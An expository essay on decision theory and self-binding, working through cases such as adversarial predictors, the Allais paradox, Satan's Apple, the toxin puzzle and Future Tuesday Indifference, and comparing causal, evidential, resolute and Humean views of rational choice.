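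Whichever box Ana buys has only a 25 per cent chance of containing the money, so she loses 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0.25 dollars on average. Evidential and functional theorists buy nothing. If Ana is a causal theorist, she uses the probabilities she had before taking her own choice into account. The seller filled both boxes if she predicted no purchase, and otherwise filled only one. The probabilities that each box is full therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one box has a probability of at least 0.5. Buying that box seems to gain Ana at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50 dollars on average, so she buys it. Once she has bought it, she agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

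Oesterheld and Conitzer then add an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers not to bring them if Ana pays 20 cents. Ana can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes, and she knows she will buy one if she sees them. She expects to lose 25 cents on Tuesday, so she pays the 20 cents. She is now certain to lose money, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

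Here Ana pays to remove an option after the prediction, whereas in Newcomb's problem she would pay only before it. On Monday she treats Tuesday's purchase like any other future event and takes it as evidence about which box is empty. On Tuesday she no longer does, because the purchase is now her present choice. An evidential theorist who expected to become a causal theorist overnight would also pay the 20 cents. Paying is a sensible response to a purchase Ana expects to make, so any mistake is in the purchase. If her only cash were in the safe, she could protect herself for free by leaving the key with a friend until Wednesday.

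The seller only has to predict slightly better than chance if she lowers the prize, even though a causal theorist might object that nobody could predict her well enough. Suppose the seller is right 55 per cent of the time and offers a prize of 2.10 dollars instead of 3. Ana will value at least one box at 1.05 dollars or more, while the seller expects to give away only 0.45 × 2.10 = 0.945 dollars. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly won 61 per cent more rounds of rock-paper-scissors against people than it had lost. Ana could make herself unpredictable by tossing a coin, but a seller who saw her toss it could empty both boxes.

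Another defence is that an agent may reasonably see a choice differently at different times. In Newcomb's problem, Ana can influence what is in the box until the forecaster makes his prediction, but not afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this explanation, and note that evidential theorists need a similar explanation when the box is glass. But they find it much harder to excuse paying the 20 cents, because nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

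Ana could also modify her theory so that on Tuesday she follows the policy she would have chosen on Monday. She would then turn down Monday's offer, because refusing both offers is certain to leave her 20 cents better off than paying, and so she would avoid the sure loss. If Tuesday's offer comes on its own, though, she would still buy a box and lose 25 cents on average. The change could also have strange effects in Newcomb's problem. If she had decided whether to eat a peppermint before the forecaster studied her, her policy would date from that moment and she would leave the safe shut, whereas she would open it without that earlier decision.

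A more promising change is to let Ana consider several estimates of what the boxes contain and judge each act by the estimate that is worst for it. She would then refuse to buy either box but still open the safe. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that orthodox causal theory needs a change at least this substantial.

### Plans that an agent cannot carry out

Ana has less reason to pay in advance if she can form a good plan and follow it. Schwarz shows in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* that a causal theorist sometimes can't do this, even if her tastes stay the same and she learns nothing about the world between her choices. Schwarz adapts the example from a case by the philosopher Arif Ahmed.

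This time the safe is empty, and the box holds 100 dollars if the forecaster expected Ana to leave the safe shut. She can leave it shut, open it, or toss a coin to decide. The forecaster always foresees which of these she will choose, but not how a coin will land. Before she looks in the box, she must also bet on whether he was right about the safe. A bet that he was right wins 25 dollars or loses 75, and a bet that he was wrong wins 75 or loses 25.

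| Plan | He expected her to leave it shut | He expected her to open it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it shut, bet he was right | 125 | −75 |
| Leave it shut, bet he was wrong | 75 | 75 |
| Open it, bet he was right | 25 | 25 |
| Open it, bet he was wrong | 175 | −25 |
| Toss a coin, bet he was right | 75 on average | −25 on average |
| Toss a coin, bet he was wrong | 125 on average | 25 on average |

Suppose Ana can settle both choices at once. If she intends to leave the safe shut and bet that the forecaster was right, she can be sure the box is full. But then she would get 175 dollars instead of 125 by opening the safe and betting that he was wrong. If she switches to that plan, she should expect the box to be empty, and another plan looks better. The only plan that still looks best once she has settled on it is to toss the coin and bet that he was wrong. The box then has an even chance of being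 full, so she expects 75 dollars.

If she has to choose one step at a time, she does better. She knows that if she makes a definite choice about the safe, she will bet that the forecaster was right, because he always is. Leaving the safe shut therefore gets her 125 dollars, while opening it would get her only 25 if the box is full, so she can rationally leave it shut. Being able to fix her bet in advance would reduce her expected winnings by 50 dollars, and Schwarz concludes that she should not use that ability if she has it. The argument relies on a version of causal theory in which an agent who finds several stable choices picks the best of them.

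Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* argues that these results are not a defect. Ana controls only her present choice, so she should treat her later choices as if they were someone else's. She is no more irrational for missing the best plan than a person whose partner refuses to cooperate.

Gallow uses the same idea to defend a more expensive failure. Ana chooses among boxes A, B and C. If the forecaster expects her to end up with A, he puts 100 dollars in B and an invoice for 100 dollars in C. If he expects B, he puts the money in C and the invoice in A, and if he expects C, he puts the money in A and the invoice in B. He is right 80 per cent of the time, and his errors are split equally between the other two boxes. After Ana names a box, she can pay an assistant 60 dollars to swap A for B, B for C, or C for A.

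Suppose she has named A, and let a be the probability that she keeps it. To a causal theorist, keeping A is worth 70a − 70 dollars, and paying 60 dollars to change to B is worth 70a − 60. Changing is better by 10 dollars whatever a is, so she pays, even though she could have named B for free at the start. The same happens whichever box she names, even if she knows about the assistant's offer beforehand. The boxes are worth nothing on average, so she loses 60 dollars on average.

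Gallow admits that Ana can't blame the forecaster for giving her poor opportunities, since someone who was indifferent between the boxes would keep the 60 dollars in the same situation. Gallow nevertheless defends her choices as an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". Fishermen who each catch what is best for them can empty a lake of fish, and Ana's successive choices can similarly leave her worse off even if each is rational. If she could give up the chance to change boxes, she would avoid the loss, and this would be worth up to 60 dollars to her.

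In the comments on Schwarz's post, Gallow raised this case as a further problem for the idea that good plans can be carried out. Schwarz answered that Ana can't rationally settle on any box, since settling on one makes another look better, and that she should stay undecided or choose at random. But Schwarz agreed that the case was still worrying if the forecaster could foresee how her indecision would end.

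### Whether Ana should regret having the key

In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky imagines an ideally rational agent who can at first take only the sealed box in Newcomb's problem and is then allowed to take both. He argues that she should not regret the extra option. If she would regret it, the fault is in her way of deciding, which will lead her to choose the worse act once it is available. On this view, Ana's willingness to pay 979,000 dollars to lose the key shows what is wrong with her theory.

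The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case which rewards irrationality. A rational person who knows that she will face it should cultivate a disposition to leave the safe shut, even though doing so is irrational. If she hasn't prepared, that was a mistake, but opening the safe is still the best she can do now. Parfit took a similar view of the father who drugs himself to defeat a robber. So for a causal theorist, paying to destroy the key before the forecast is the right response to an unusual situation.

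Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the forecaster doesn't reward irrationality, because he rewards anyone he expects to leave the safe shut, however she reaches that decision. He would be unfair if he gave a million dollars only to people who decide in a particular way, such as by always picking the act that comes first in the alphabet. They also think that a correct theory should endorse its own use, whereas a causal theorist would change how she makes future decisions if she could. The causal theorist can reply that she would do so only because of how the forecaster will react, just as the father had good reason to become irrational for an hour.

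Both sides can agree that if Ana will open the safe whenever she can, she should get rid of the key before the forecast. They disagree about whether a fully rational person would need to. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that authors often say one theory outperforms another without defining good performance, and proposes comparing how a population would fare if education or policy made everyone follow a given theory. In Newcomb's problem, the result would depend on when people were taught. If the forecaster studied people after schools had taught them all to leave the safe shut, most would find a million dollars in the box. If schools taught them only after he had filled the boxes, each person who left the safe shut as a result would lose 1,000 dollars.

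## Whether firm resolve can replace destroying the option

Supporters of functional decision theory hold that they never need to bind themselves, because they already act in the way they would have wanted to commit to. We can make a similar claim about choices nobody has predicted. Ana can keep the key and leave the safe shut, so paying to destroy the key makes sense only if she expects to open the safe when she shouldn't. On this argument, an ideally rational agent would never pay to lose an option, and Ana's willingness to pay shows a defect in how she chooses.

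The argument doesn't apply to the robber, who can't see Ana's resolve and would attack anyway. It also doesn't apply if resisting temptation is unpleasant. If her tastes change, as they do under present bias, people can disagree about which tastes she should act on. A fair test needs a case where her tastes stay fixed, the unused option doesn't bother her and nobody else is involved. In at least two such cases, she would still want to get rid of an option.

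### A million dollars that Ana would pay to lose

Suppose Ana has a ticket for Friday's lottery, with an 11 per cent chance of winning. The organisers have already put a cheque for 1 million dollars in her safe, but she can cash it only if her ticket wins. If it wins, she can either take the cheque or leave it in the safe and draw one ball at random from a bag of ten red balls and one white. A red ball pays 5 million dollars and the white ball pays nothing. If her ticket loses, she gets nothing.

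On Monday, planning to draw a ball gives her a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, and planning to open the safe gives her an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. Many people would plan to draw the ball, giving up one percentage point for a prize five times as large. But once the ticket has won, she has to choose between a certain million and a gamble that might leave her with nothing, and many people would then take the million. This pattern of preferences is a version of the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais.

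Nobody who maximises expected utility has both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning 5 million has a utility of 1, and winning 1 million has a utility of x, then Monday's preference requires 0.10 to be greater than 0.11x, so x must be below 10/11. Friday's preference requires x to be above 10/11. Winning the draw divides the probability of each prize by 0.11, which can't change which option has the higher expected utility.

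Ana must therefore rank gambles in some other way. Suppose she counts a certain prize at its full utility, but counts any gamble at four fifths of its expected utility. If 1 million has a utility of 1 and 5 million a utility of 1.2, her values on Monday are:

- Drawing a ball if she wins: 0.8 × 0.10 × 1.2 = 0.096
- Opening the safe if she wins: 0.8 × 0.11 × 1 = 0.088

If the ticket wins, her values on Friday are:

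- Drawing a ball: 0.8 × 10/11 × 1.2 = about 0.87
- Opening the safe: 1

On Monday she wants to draw a ball, but she knows that on Friday she would open the safe. Destroying the key would solve the problem and is worth 0.008 to her, as much as raising her chance of a million from 11 to 12 per cent. Her liking for money hasn't changed, and nothing that happens on Friday surprises her. Her case fails the condition that the plan that is best now stays best later.

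### Satan's Apple

Ana's second problem comes from Satan's Apple, a puzzle from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003). The version in *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) is as follows. Satan cuts an apple in half, cuts the remaining half in half, and so on without end. He offers Eve the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and has offered her every piece within two minutes. Eating a piece gives her utility equal to its size, so the whole apple would give her 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she must leave the Garden of Eden, which lowers her utility by 10.

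Eve does better to accept any given piece, whatever she does about the others. If she will accept infinitely many others, refusing this one won't save her, and if she will accept only finitely many others, one more is harmless. So she accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when refusing them all would have left her with 0.

Suppose the apple is in Ana's safe and she has to unlock it for each piece. If she destroys the key after the seventh piece, she gets 127/128 of the apple and avoids the penalty. Waiting for the eighth would give her 255/256, and one more piece always gives her more, so the condition that a best option exists fails. In such cases, Meacham allows an agent to choose any option close enough to the upper limit. If within a thousandth of the whole apple is close enough, Ana can destroy the key after ten pieces.

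She can't solve this problem by working backwards from the last choice, because there isn't one. But if she is going to use each option when it comes, giving up nearly all of them is clearly better than keeping them all.

### Sophisticated and resolute choice

Sophisticated agents foresee their later choices and plan around them. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed an alternative he called resolute choice. *Rationality, preference satisfaction and anomalous intentions* (Fumagalli, 2021) describes a resolute agent as one who works out which course of action she prefers at the start and then sticks to it. A resolute Ana keeps the key, and if her ticket wins, she draws a ball even though a fresh evaluation would favour the cheque.

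| How Ana chooses | What she does with the key | What she does if she wins | Value on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Keeps it | Opens the safe | 0.088 |
| Sophisticated | Pays to destroy it | Draws a ball | 0.096, less the fee |
| Resolute | Keeps it | Draws a ball | 0.096 |

The resolute Ana does best by Monday's standards. The sophisticated Ana gets the same gamble but pays for it, and if her ticket loses, she has paid and won nothing. This seems to support the argument against self-binding, since she could have had the gamble for free.

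But on Friday, after her ticket has won, Ana can ask why Monday's standards should matter. She is now certain of a million if she wants it, and her ticket can no longer lose. Strotz thought it irrational to follow a plan merely because it was once the best. A defender of resolute choice can reply that Ana's attitude to risk covered everything that might have happened, including a losing ticket, and that a risk she has already run still counts. Someone who evaluates only what is ahead of her will not accept this. Their disagreement is about what a rational person should evaluate and doesn't depend on how much willpower she has.

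Gauthier reached a similar view by thinking about agreements. His "constrained maximiser" keeps a bargain with people she expects to keep it too, even if she could gain by cheating, because people offer better bargains to someone they trust. Gauthier extended the idea to plans that a person makes alone. On this view, she can rationally carry out a plan that is part of the best overall course of action she could adopt, even if the last step makes her worse off.

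However, Gauthier's later view, discussed earlier with the man who ignores threats, seems to imply that Ana should abandon her plan to draw a ball if her ticket wins. On this view, she should keep to a plan only if she has reason to believe, when she acts, that adopting it has left her better off. Without the plan, once her ticket had won, she would be taking a certain million, which she prefers. With the apple, a plan to stop after ten pieces still passes the test at the eleventh, because without any plan she would have lost 9 units. So people who believe in sticking to plans can still disagree about which plans to stick to.

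### The toxin puzzle

When Ana draws a ball on Friday, she has a good chance of winning 5 million dollars, so her case doesn't test resolve by itself. For that, we need an act that does her no good when the time comes. The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised such a case in 1983, and Fumagalli discusses it at length.

A billionaire shows Ana a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay her $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. She can keep the money even if she changes her mind after it arrives and doesn't drink the toxin. But she may not arrange outside incentives, hire a hypnotist or make herself forget the facts.

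If she could sign a contract to pay a friend 2 million dollars if she didn't drink, she would have a good reason to drink and could easily intend to. The rules forbid her from binding herself this way, so she has to rely on her resolve.

Kavka thought resolve would not be enough. Ana knows tonight that by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and that drinking will then only make her ill for a day. If she expects to change her mind, she can't sincerely intend to drink, so the scanner detects no intention and she gets nothing. Gauthier and McClennen think she can rationally both form the intention and drink. She would do even better to form the intention and then pour the toxin away, but she can't plan to do that, and the best plan she can make is to intend to drink and then drink.

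Michael Bratman's theory of planning might seem to help Ana. *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* (van Hees and Roy 2007) explains that, for Bratman, rational people who have formed an intention won't be disposed to reconsider it unless something unforeseen happens. This saves them from deliberating again and lets them and others build further plans on it. Nothing unforeseen happens to Ana between midnight and the afternoon, so perhaps she should drink.

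Bratman nevertheless agrees with Kavka. In the afternoon, Ana controls only what she does from then on, so she can no longer affect whether she gets the money. Stable plans are useful to people because thinking takes them time and effort, but this gives an ideal agent no reason to drink. Van Hees and Roy find that if an ideal agent's intentions have no effects of their own, they add nothing to her plan of action except a way of breaking ties. In the toxin puzzle, the intention does have an effect of its own, since it earns Ana a million dollars, but drinking the toxin earns her nothing.

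Another worry is that if intending to drink gave Ana a new reason to drink, she could give herself a reason to do anything just by intending to do it. Richard Holton and John Broome reject this kind of "bootstrapping". Gauthier answers that her reason to drink comes from the million dollars, which gave her a reason to form the intention, and not from the intention itself. But a reason to be in a state of mind isn't obviously a reason to do what that state of mind leads to. Parfit made the same point about the father who drugs himself.

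Holton's own account of resolve is less demanding for Ana. He distinguishes whether it is rational to reopen a question from what it would be rational to do after reopening it. For example, someone who has resolved to run every morning may be right not to reconsider in bed, even though she would stay there if she did. Ana might likewise draw a ball on Friday without asking herself again whether she wants the cheque. This could often work for real people, but it is less helpful to an ideal agent, who can reconsider without effort and sees at once what the answer would be.

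Fumagalli argues that Kavka's position becomes absurd when following through costs very little. Suppose the billionaire will pay Ana the million if she intends to give 1 dollar of it back. On Kavka's reasoning, she still can't rationally form the intention, because she will be a dollar better off if she keeps everything. Fumagalli thinks she plainly can, but also rejects Gauthier's claim that she always can, because whether she can depends on how well she controls her intentions. Few people could intend to give back 999,999 dollars in order to keep 1 dollar.

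The example is better evidence that resolve can be enough in practice than that following through is rational. Most of us would return the dollar, but probably out of gratitude or because we like to keep our word. Fumagalli says that we can raise the sum until it outweighs such motives, but the intention then also becomes harder to form.

An agent's beliefs about what she will do also matter. In another of Fumagalli's versions, the agent is sure that she will drink the toxin whatever happens, so she can easily intend to. If Ana is equally sure, she gets the million without binding herself, but she can't become sure just by knowing that it would be useful.

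### Judging each moment alone

In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) denies that a bad series of choices shows that anyone has been irrational. Hedden argues that a person's options at a given moment are the decisions she can make then. She can't decide on and complete a week-long sequence of acts all at once, so it makes no sense to call the sequence itself rational or irrational. We can only ask whether each decision was rational, given what she believed and wanted when she made it.

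One of Hedden's examples is Parfit's Russian nobleman, who is a socialist at 20 and knows that he will be a conservative by 60. At 20 he can sign away $50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. Each self prefers to give, whatever the other does, but both would rather that neither gave than that both did, because the two gifts would cancel out. Hedden compares the two selves to the prisoners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, who each do better by betraying the other but would both be better off if neither did. We don't usually call the pair of prisoners irrational, and Hedden thinks we shouldn't call the nobleman's life as a whole irrational either.

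What Ana should do on Monday then depends on whether she expects to carry out her decision on Friday. If she believes that she will carry out whatever she decides, she should decide to draw a ball, and paying to destroy the key would be a mistake. If she believes that her decision will make no difference on Friday, destroying the key is her best option. Suppose she thinks her resolve has a probability r of holding. Keeping the key is then worth 0.088 + 0.008r to her, so destroying it is worth 0.008 × (1 − r), which falls to zero only if her resolve is certain to hold. If r is 0.9, she should pay no more to destroy the key than she would to raise her chance of a million by 0.08 of a percentage point.

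Arntzenius and colleagues also reject special rules for whole sequences of choices. In another of their puzzles, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven in return for one more day in Hell first. He accepts, and each evening God makes him the same offer again. Each deal is a good one, but he spends eternity in Hell. They consider saying that each choice was rational but the pattern was not, and object that this verdict couldn't motivate him, because he only ever faces one decision at a time.

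This goes against a common way of arguing in decision theory. A money pump is a series of trades, each of which an agent welcomes, that together leave her worse off. Someone who prefers apple pie to blueberry, blueberry to cherry and cherry to apple might start with one of each, pay 10 cents for each of three swaps and end up with the same pies and 30 cents less. Many philosophers conclude that her preferences are irrational. Hedden agrees that circular preferences may well be irrational, but thinks we need a separate argument to show it. An accurate view of one's own talents can also leave a person worse off, because people with an inflated view tend to be happier and more successful, but that doesn't make accuracy irrational.

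Satan's Apple makes the common argument look even weaker. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014) point out in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* that it exposes people to a money pump even though their preferences have no obvious defect. If neither binding nor a better account of how people deliberate can rescue them, a money pump doesn't prove that its victim was irrational. Ana's willingness to pay to escape her own later choices wouldn't prove that she was irrational either.

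Still, Hedden's view has a problem. If Ana pays to destroy a key every week, when she could have left the safe shut for free each time, she seems to be going wrong in a way that no single week reveals. Hedden mentions one possible explanation, that rationality might require the ability to bind one's later self by deciding. The toxin puzzle is a reason to doubt that anyone has that ability whenever it would be useful.

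### Is being unable to bind oneself an excuse?

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that Eve's choices end badly but still defend standard decision theory. Meacham quotes their conclusion that "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind" and turns it into a general principle. If a decision rule gives a bad result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the rule. On this view, Eve follows a good rule and does badly because she has no way to lock up the rest of the apple.

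Meacham distinguishes two possible meanings of "binding". It could be an extra act, such as destroying a key, that takes Eve straight to the result of some plan, or extra willpower that lets her carry out whatever she has planned. Arntzenius and colleagues must mean an extra act, because willpower would not help an agent who always follows standard decision theory. She would use it to do what the theory recommends at each step, as she would have done anyway. If she used it to refuse the eleventh piece, she would no longer be following the theory. So telling Ana to be resolute amounts to telling her to follow a different rule.

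Meacham rejects the excuse by comparing it to another. In a well-known problem, Death has written down a highly reliable prediction of whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and the man will die if the prediction is right. Under causal decision theory, as soon as he leans towards one city, the other looks safer. Some philosophers reply that he could toss a coin, which would give him an even chance of living if Death couldn't predict it. Meacham answers that this changes the problem, because the original man has no such coin. We don't excuse a rule that gives ignorant people bad advice on the ground that they would do better if they were omniscient. Likewise, it doesn't help Eve to hear that she would be fine if she had a key to destroy.

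The excuse would also cover a case that most people would find embarrassing. Suppose the man is an hour's walk from either city, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still outside. He sets off for Aleppo, but doing so makes him think that Death is waiting there, so he turns round. Then he thinks the same about Damascus. He wanders back and forth for four hours, tired and thirsty, although he could have foreseen this. If he could give up the option of turning back, he would choose a city and go there at once. The principle that Meacham attacks implies that his wandering does not count against the theory he follows.

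Meacham accepts a weaker excuse, which is that a rule isn't at fault for a bad result that no rule could avoid without binding. But some rules do avoid it. Under what Meacham calls cohesive decision theory, an agent evaluates complete strategies, each of which specifies what to do in every decision she could face. In simplified notation, the value of a strategy S is

V(S) = Σ p(w, given S) × u(w)

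where p and u are the probabilities and utilities that she starts with and w ranges over the ways the world might be. At each moment she does whatever the best strategy specifies for that moment. She therefore does what she would have bound herself to do, without having to bind herself. Under this theory, Eve may stop after a large number of pieces, although nothing requires her to. The theories of Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen go further, and require her to stop if she has already planned to.

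Meacham seems right that the excuse fails. But cohesive theory gives bad advice to people who won't follow it perfectly, as Meacham acknowledges with the example of an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar. Her best strategy is to go to the bar and not drink, so the theory recommends going, even if she expects to drink there. In Ana's case, suppose the safe holds whisky and keeping the key has some small benefit, such as letting her reach her passport. Her best strategy is to keep the key and leave the whisky alone, so the theory recommends keeping it. If she expects to drink the whisky, she should ignore this advice and get rid of the key. We can criticise her for being someone who will drink and still think she is right to take that into account.

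### Choosing by steps and choosing directly

The philosopher Arif Ahmed offers a precise test of when a pattern of choices is defective, in *Rational choice*. He wants a definition of irrationality that would give anyone who is irrational a reason to change, by her own standards. Let T be a sequence of choices with a finite number of steps, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does. Write T* for the set of all its possible outcomes, C(T*) for those she would accept if she could pick directly from that set, and C*(T) for those she might reach by choosing step by step. Her choices are rational if and only if, for every such sequence,

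C*(T) ⊆ C(T*)

In words, she must never reach an outcome by steps that she wouldn't have picked directly.

Suppose Ana always takes the larger of two amounts of wine, but would choose exactly one glass if she could have any amount. At a party the host offers her one glass and, if she accepts, offers her a second. If she takes the first she will also take the second, so she will end up with none or two when she wanted one. If the host offers beforehand to lock up the rest after one glass, she should accept. *Rational choice* contains a proof that an irrational agent who foresees her own choices will always face some sequence like this, where she strictly prefers having an outcome forced on her to making the choices herself.

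The definition also explains what is wrong with paying for the lock. If the host charges a dollar, the possible outcomes are no wine, one glass, two glasses, and one glass with a dollar less. Ana would pick one glass without the charge if she could choose directly, but she pays the dollar, which violates the definition. If the lock is free, she gets what she would have picked, so that sequence doesn't make her irrational. She is still irrational by Ahmed's definition because of what she would do at a party with no lock.

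This gives the argument against self-binding a clear form and shows its limits. The argument doesn't apply to the 500 dollars Ana gives up to deter a robber, because she can't keep both the key and the money by her own choices alone. It also doesn't show that avoiding temptation is irrational if one glass after a struggle is worse for her than one glass without a struggle. Nor does it cover Satan's Apple, where the sequence never ends and there is no number of pieces she would pick directly.

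Changes of taste are harder to classify. Ahmed mentions Ulysses as an example of someone who has foresight but is irrational. Elsewhere he considers a man who cares about pain today but not about pain next Tuesday, and who can therefore be led into a series of bad trades when Tuesday comes. Ahmed says this shows that the man's patterns of choice on the two days clash, not that either pattern is irrational. We could say the same of Ulysses before and after he hears the Sirens, and of Ana before and after an urge to spend.

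Ahmed extends the definition to choices under uncertainty, and by the extended definition Ana's preferences about the draw are at fault. If she opens the safe on Friday, she has reached an 11 per cent chance of 1 million by steps, when she would have picked a 10 per cent chance of 5 million directly. Being resolute doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that in a second draw a losing ticket also pays 1 million. A plan to open the safe after a win would then guarantee her a million, and she would pick that directly over any plan that might leave her with nothing. But after a win she faces the same choice between the cheque and the bag as in the original draw. If she always opens the safe, she goes wrong in the original draw, and if she always draws a ball, she goes wrong in the second.

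Ana could avoid both mistakes by drawing a ball in the original draw and opening the safe in the second. Ahmed's definition rules this out because it requires her to choose the same way whenever she has the same options and the same information about what can still happen. If Ana is resolute, she rejects that requirement because she thinks that what a losing ticket would have paid still matters after her ticket has won. She had the same disagreement with herself on Friday. If she can't accept that past risks matter, she should give up her preferences about the draw, which would leave her no reason to destroy the key.

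In cases without uncertainty, Ahmed's definition is more lenient than most and even allows some circular preferences, provided that the agent chooses her steps well. Quinn's self-torturer, who accepts a little more pain each week for 10,000 dollars, can rationally prefer every single increase and still not want to end up in agony. Ahmed thinks he should choose among all the outcomes he can still reach, rather than compare only the outcomes of accepting and refusing this week's offer. If he chooses this way, he doesn't need to destroy the device, but at some point he has to refuse an increase that he would have accepted if it had been the only one on offer.

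## Wanting the loss itself, and accepting lasting harm to oneself

Under Ahmed's definition, Ana is irrational only if her steps lead to an outcome that she would not have picked directly. Suppose she destroys the key because she wants to be without the 10,000 dollars, and would have picked that outcome from any list that included it. She is not trying to escape a temptation, deter a robber or influence a forecaster. She gets what she wants, so anyone who calls her irrational has to criticize the want itself.

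### A utility scale turned upside down

When Ana wanted the money, having 10,000 dollars had a utility of 1 for her and having nothing had a utility of 0. If she wants to be rid of it, we can swap the two numbers without changing the rest of the theory. Suppose she can either throw the key into a river, with a 10 per cent chance that someone will return it, or take out the notes and burn them.

- Throwing away the key: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9
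- Burning the notes: 1

If Ana wants to lose her money for its own sake, she should burn the notes. She can use expected utility theory to work out how best to lose the money, but the theory gives her no reason to want to keep it. Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* sets out the theory's main requirements of coherence, which include transitivity and independence. Under independence, if Ana prefers A to B, she must also prefer a gamble that might give her A to an otherwise identical gamble that might give her B. These requirements concern how her preferences fit together, and none of them is about money, health or survival.

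The best-known statement of this view comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume argues that reason is concerned with truth and falsehood, and that a passion, like thirst, cannot be false because it does not represent anything. We can call a passion unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or if it leads us to choose means that won't achieve our end. Ana would be unreasonable in the first way if she destroyed the notes because she thought they carried a curse, and in the second if she threw the key into a puddle. Otherwise, Hume says, "'Tis not contrary to reason for me to chuse my total ruin".

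Hume also thinks it is not contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is the lesser good. Modern decision theory is stricter, because it allows Ana to choose her ruin but requires her other choices to be consistent with that one.

### The charge that utility theory is empty

The objection that a theory of temptation can explain any single act also applies to utility theory in general, because for any act there is some utility function that makes it the best one available. Critics complain that utility theory explains nothing because it permits every act. Saying that Ana threw away the key because doing so maximised her utility only tells us that she threw it away, unless we have another way to find out what she wants.

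One way to find out what Ana wants is to look at her other choices. Suppose she pays 200 dollars a year to insure the notes against theft. If all she cares about is being without the money, this makes no sense, because the insurance pays out only if the notes are stolen, and it would then give her back what she wanted to lose. By the independence axiom, she should refuse the insurance even if it is free. Ana can rationally want any one thing, but some combinations of wants are ruled out. Circular preferences are another example, since no utility function can represent them.

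A critic can reply that Ana may care how she loses the money, and that being robbed is worse than throwing it away. That is plausible, but people could explain away any inconsistency in a similar way. Someone with circular preferences could say that having the safe after turning down a painting is a different outcome from having it after turning down a boat. If we distinguish outcomes this finely, the same outcome never appears in two choices, so no two choices can conflict. The philosopher John Broome argues in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we therefore need rules about which differences a person can rationally care about. If he is right, a Humean who wants consistency to rule anything out has to make some judgements about aims.

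The Humean's best answer is to let Ana draw the distinctions and then check whether her other choices fit them. If she minds being robbed but not being poor, she should refuse to insure the notes against damp, because damp would destroy them without anyone robbing her. She can always add another distinction, but each one has consequences for further choices, which we can also check.

Wedgwood shows why it doesn't help to define preference so that the axioms hold automatically. Suppose "Ana prefers A to B" just means that she expects more money from A. Her preferences are then sure to be transitive. But she would also "prefer" keeping the 10,000 dollars while she was throwing away the key, so the word would have little to do with what it is rational for her to choose.

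### Aims that may be irrational in themselves

Wedgwood himself holds that a rational choice maximises expected goodness, where goodness is objective and doesn't depend on what the agent prefers. On this view, if being without the money is in no way good, Ana can be perfectly consistent and still choose irrationally.

Parfit similarly argues in *Reasons and Persons* that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and even more irrational to want something worth avoiding. Many odd attitudes are not irrational on his view, such as hating the sound of squeaking chalk or taking a fancy to the idea of parsley on the moon. It can even make sense to choose the worse of two pains, as a penance or to become tougher. Ana might have a reason like this for scarring her thumb. Parfit's criticism applies to someone who wants to feel pain that he will hate, and who expects nothing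 from it.

One of Parfit's examples is the man, mentioned earlier, who doesn't care about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be just as bad as on any other day, that he will be the one who suffers it, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. He has made no mistake by Hume's two tests, but Parfit thinks he is irrational because the day of the week is no reason to prefer agony.

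This man does mind the pain when Tuesday comes, so a Humean could say, as Ahmed does, that his attitudes on different days merely clash. The philosopher Sharon Street removes the clash by imagining Indy, a man who is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesdays. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains her argument that Indy would feel detached from the pain, as a Buddhist monk might on hot coals. He would hardly suffer, so his preference would no longer seem so irrational.

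But in that case Indy may just be avoiding suffering, like everyone else. To find out, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday, during which he will wrongly believe it is Wednesday and so feel no detachment, and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, but if he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man. A Humean can still consistently insist that he is only very unlike us, but few people will find that easy to believe of someone who accepts agony because it falls on a Tuesday.

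Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), criticises a more common kind of indifference. He holds that if Ana will have a reason to speak Italian in Italy next year, she has a reason to learn it now, whether or not she currently cares. If she ignored this reason, she would be treating her future self as less real than her present one. On this view, if she will need the 10,000 dollars for an operation next year, she also has a reason not to destroy the key today. A Humean would say she has that reason only if something she wants now depends on keeping the key.

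Nagel also describes a person who wants today to eat a persimmon tomorrow, although the desire will not last. If only present desires give reasons, she seems to have a reason to make sure she gets a persimmon she won't want, and Nagel thinks acting on it would be clearly irrational. Humeans can't disregard present desires about the future, because they need them to explain why anyone saves for old age. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* argues that the Humean view, properly understood, can account for both kinds of conduct. The Humean view still makes prudence depend on whether a person happens to care about her future, and Nagel objects that she ought to care about it.

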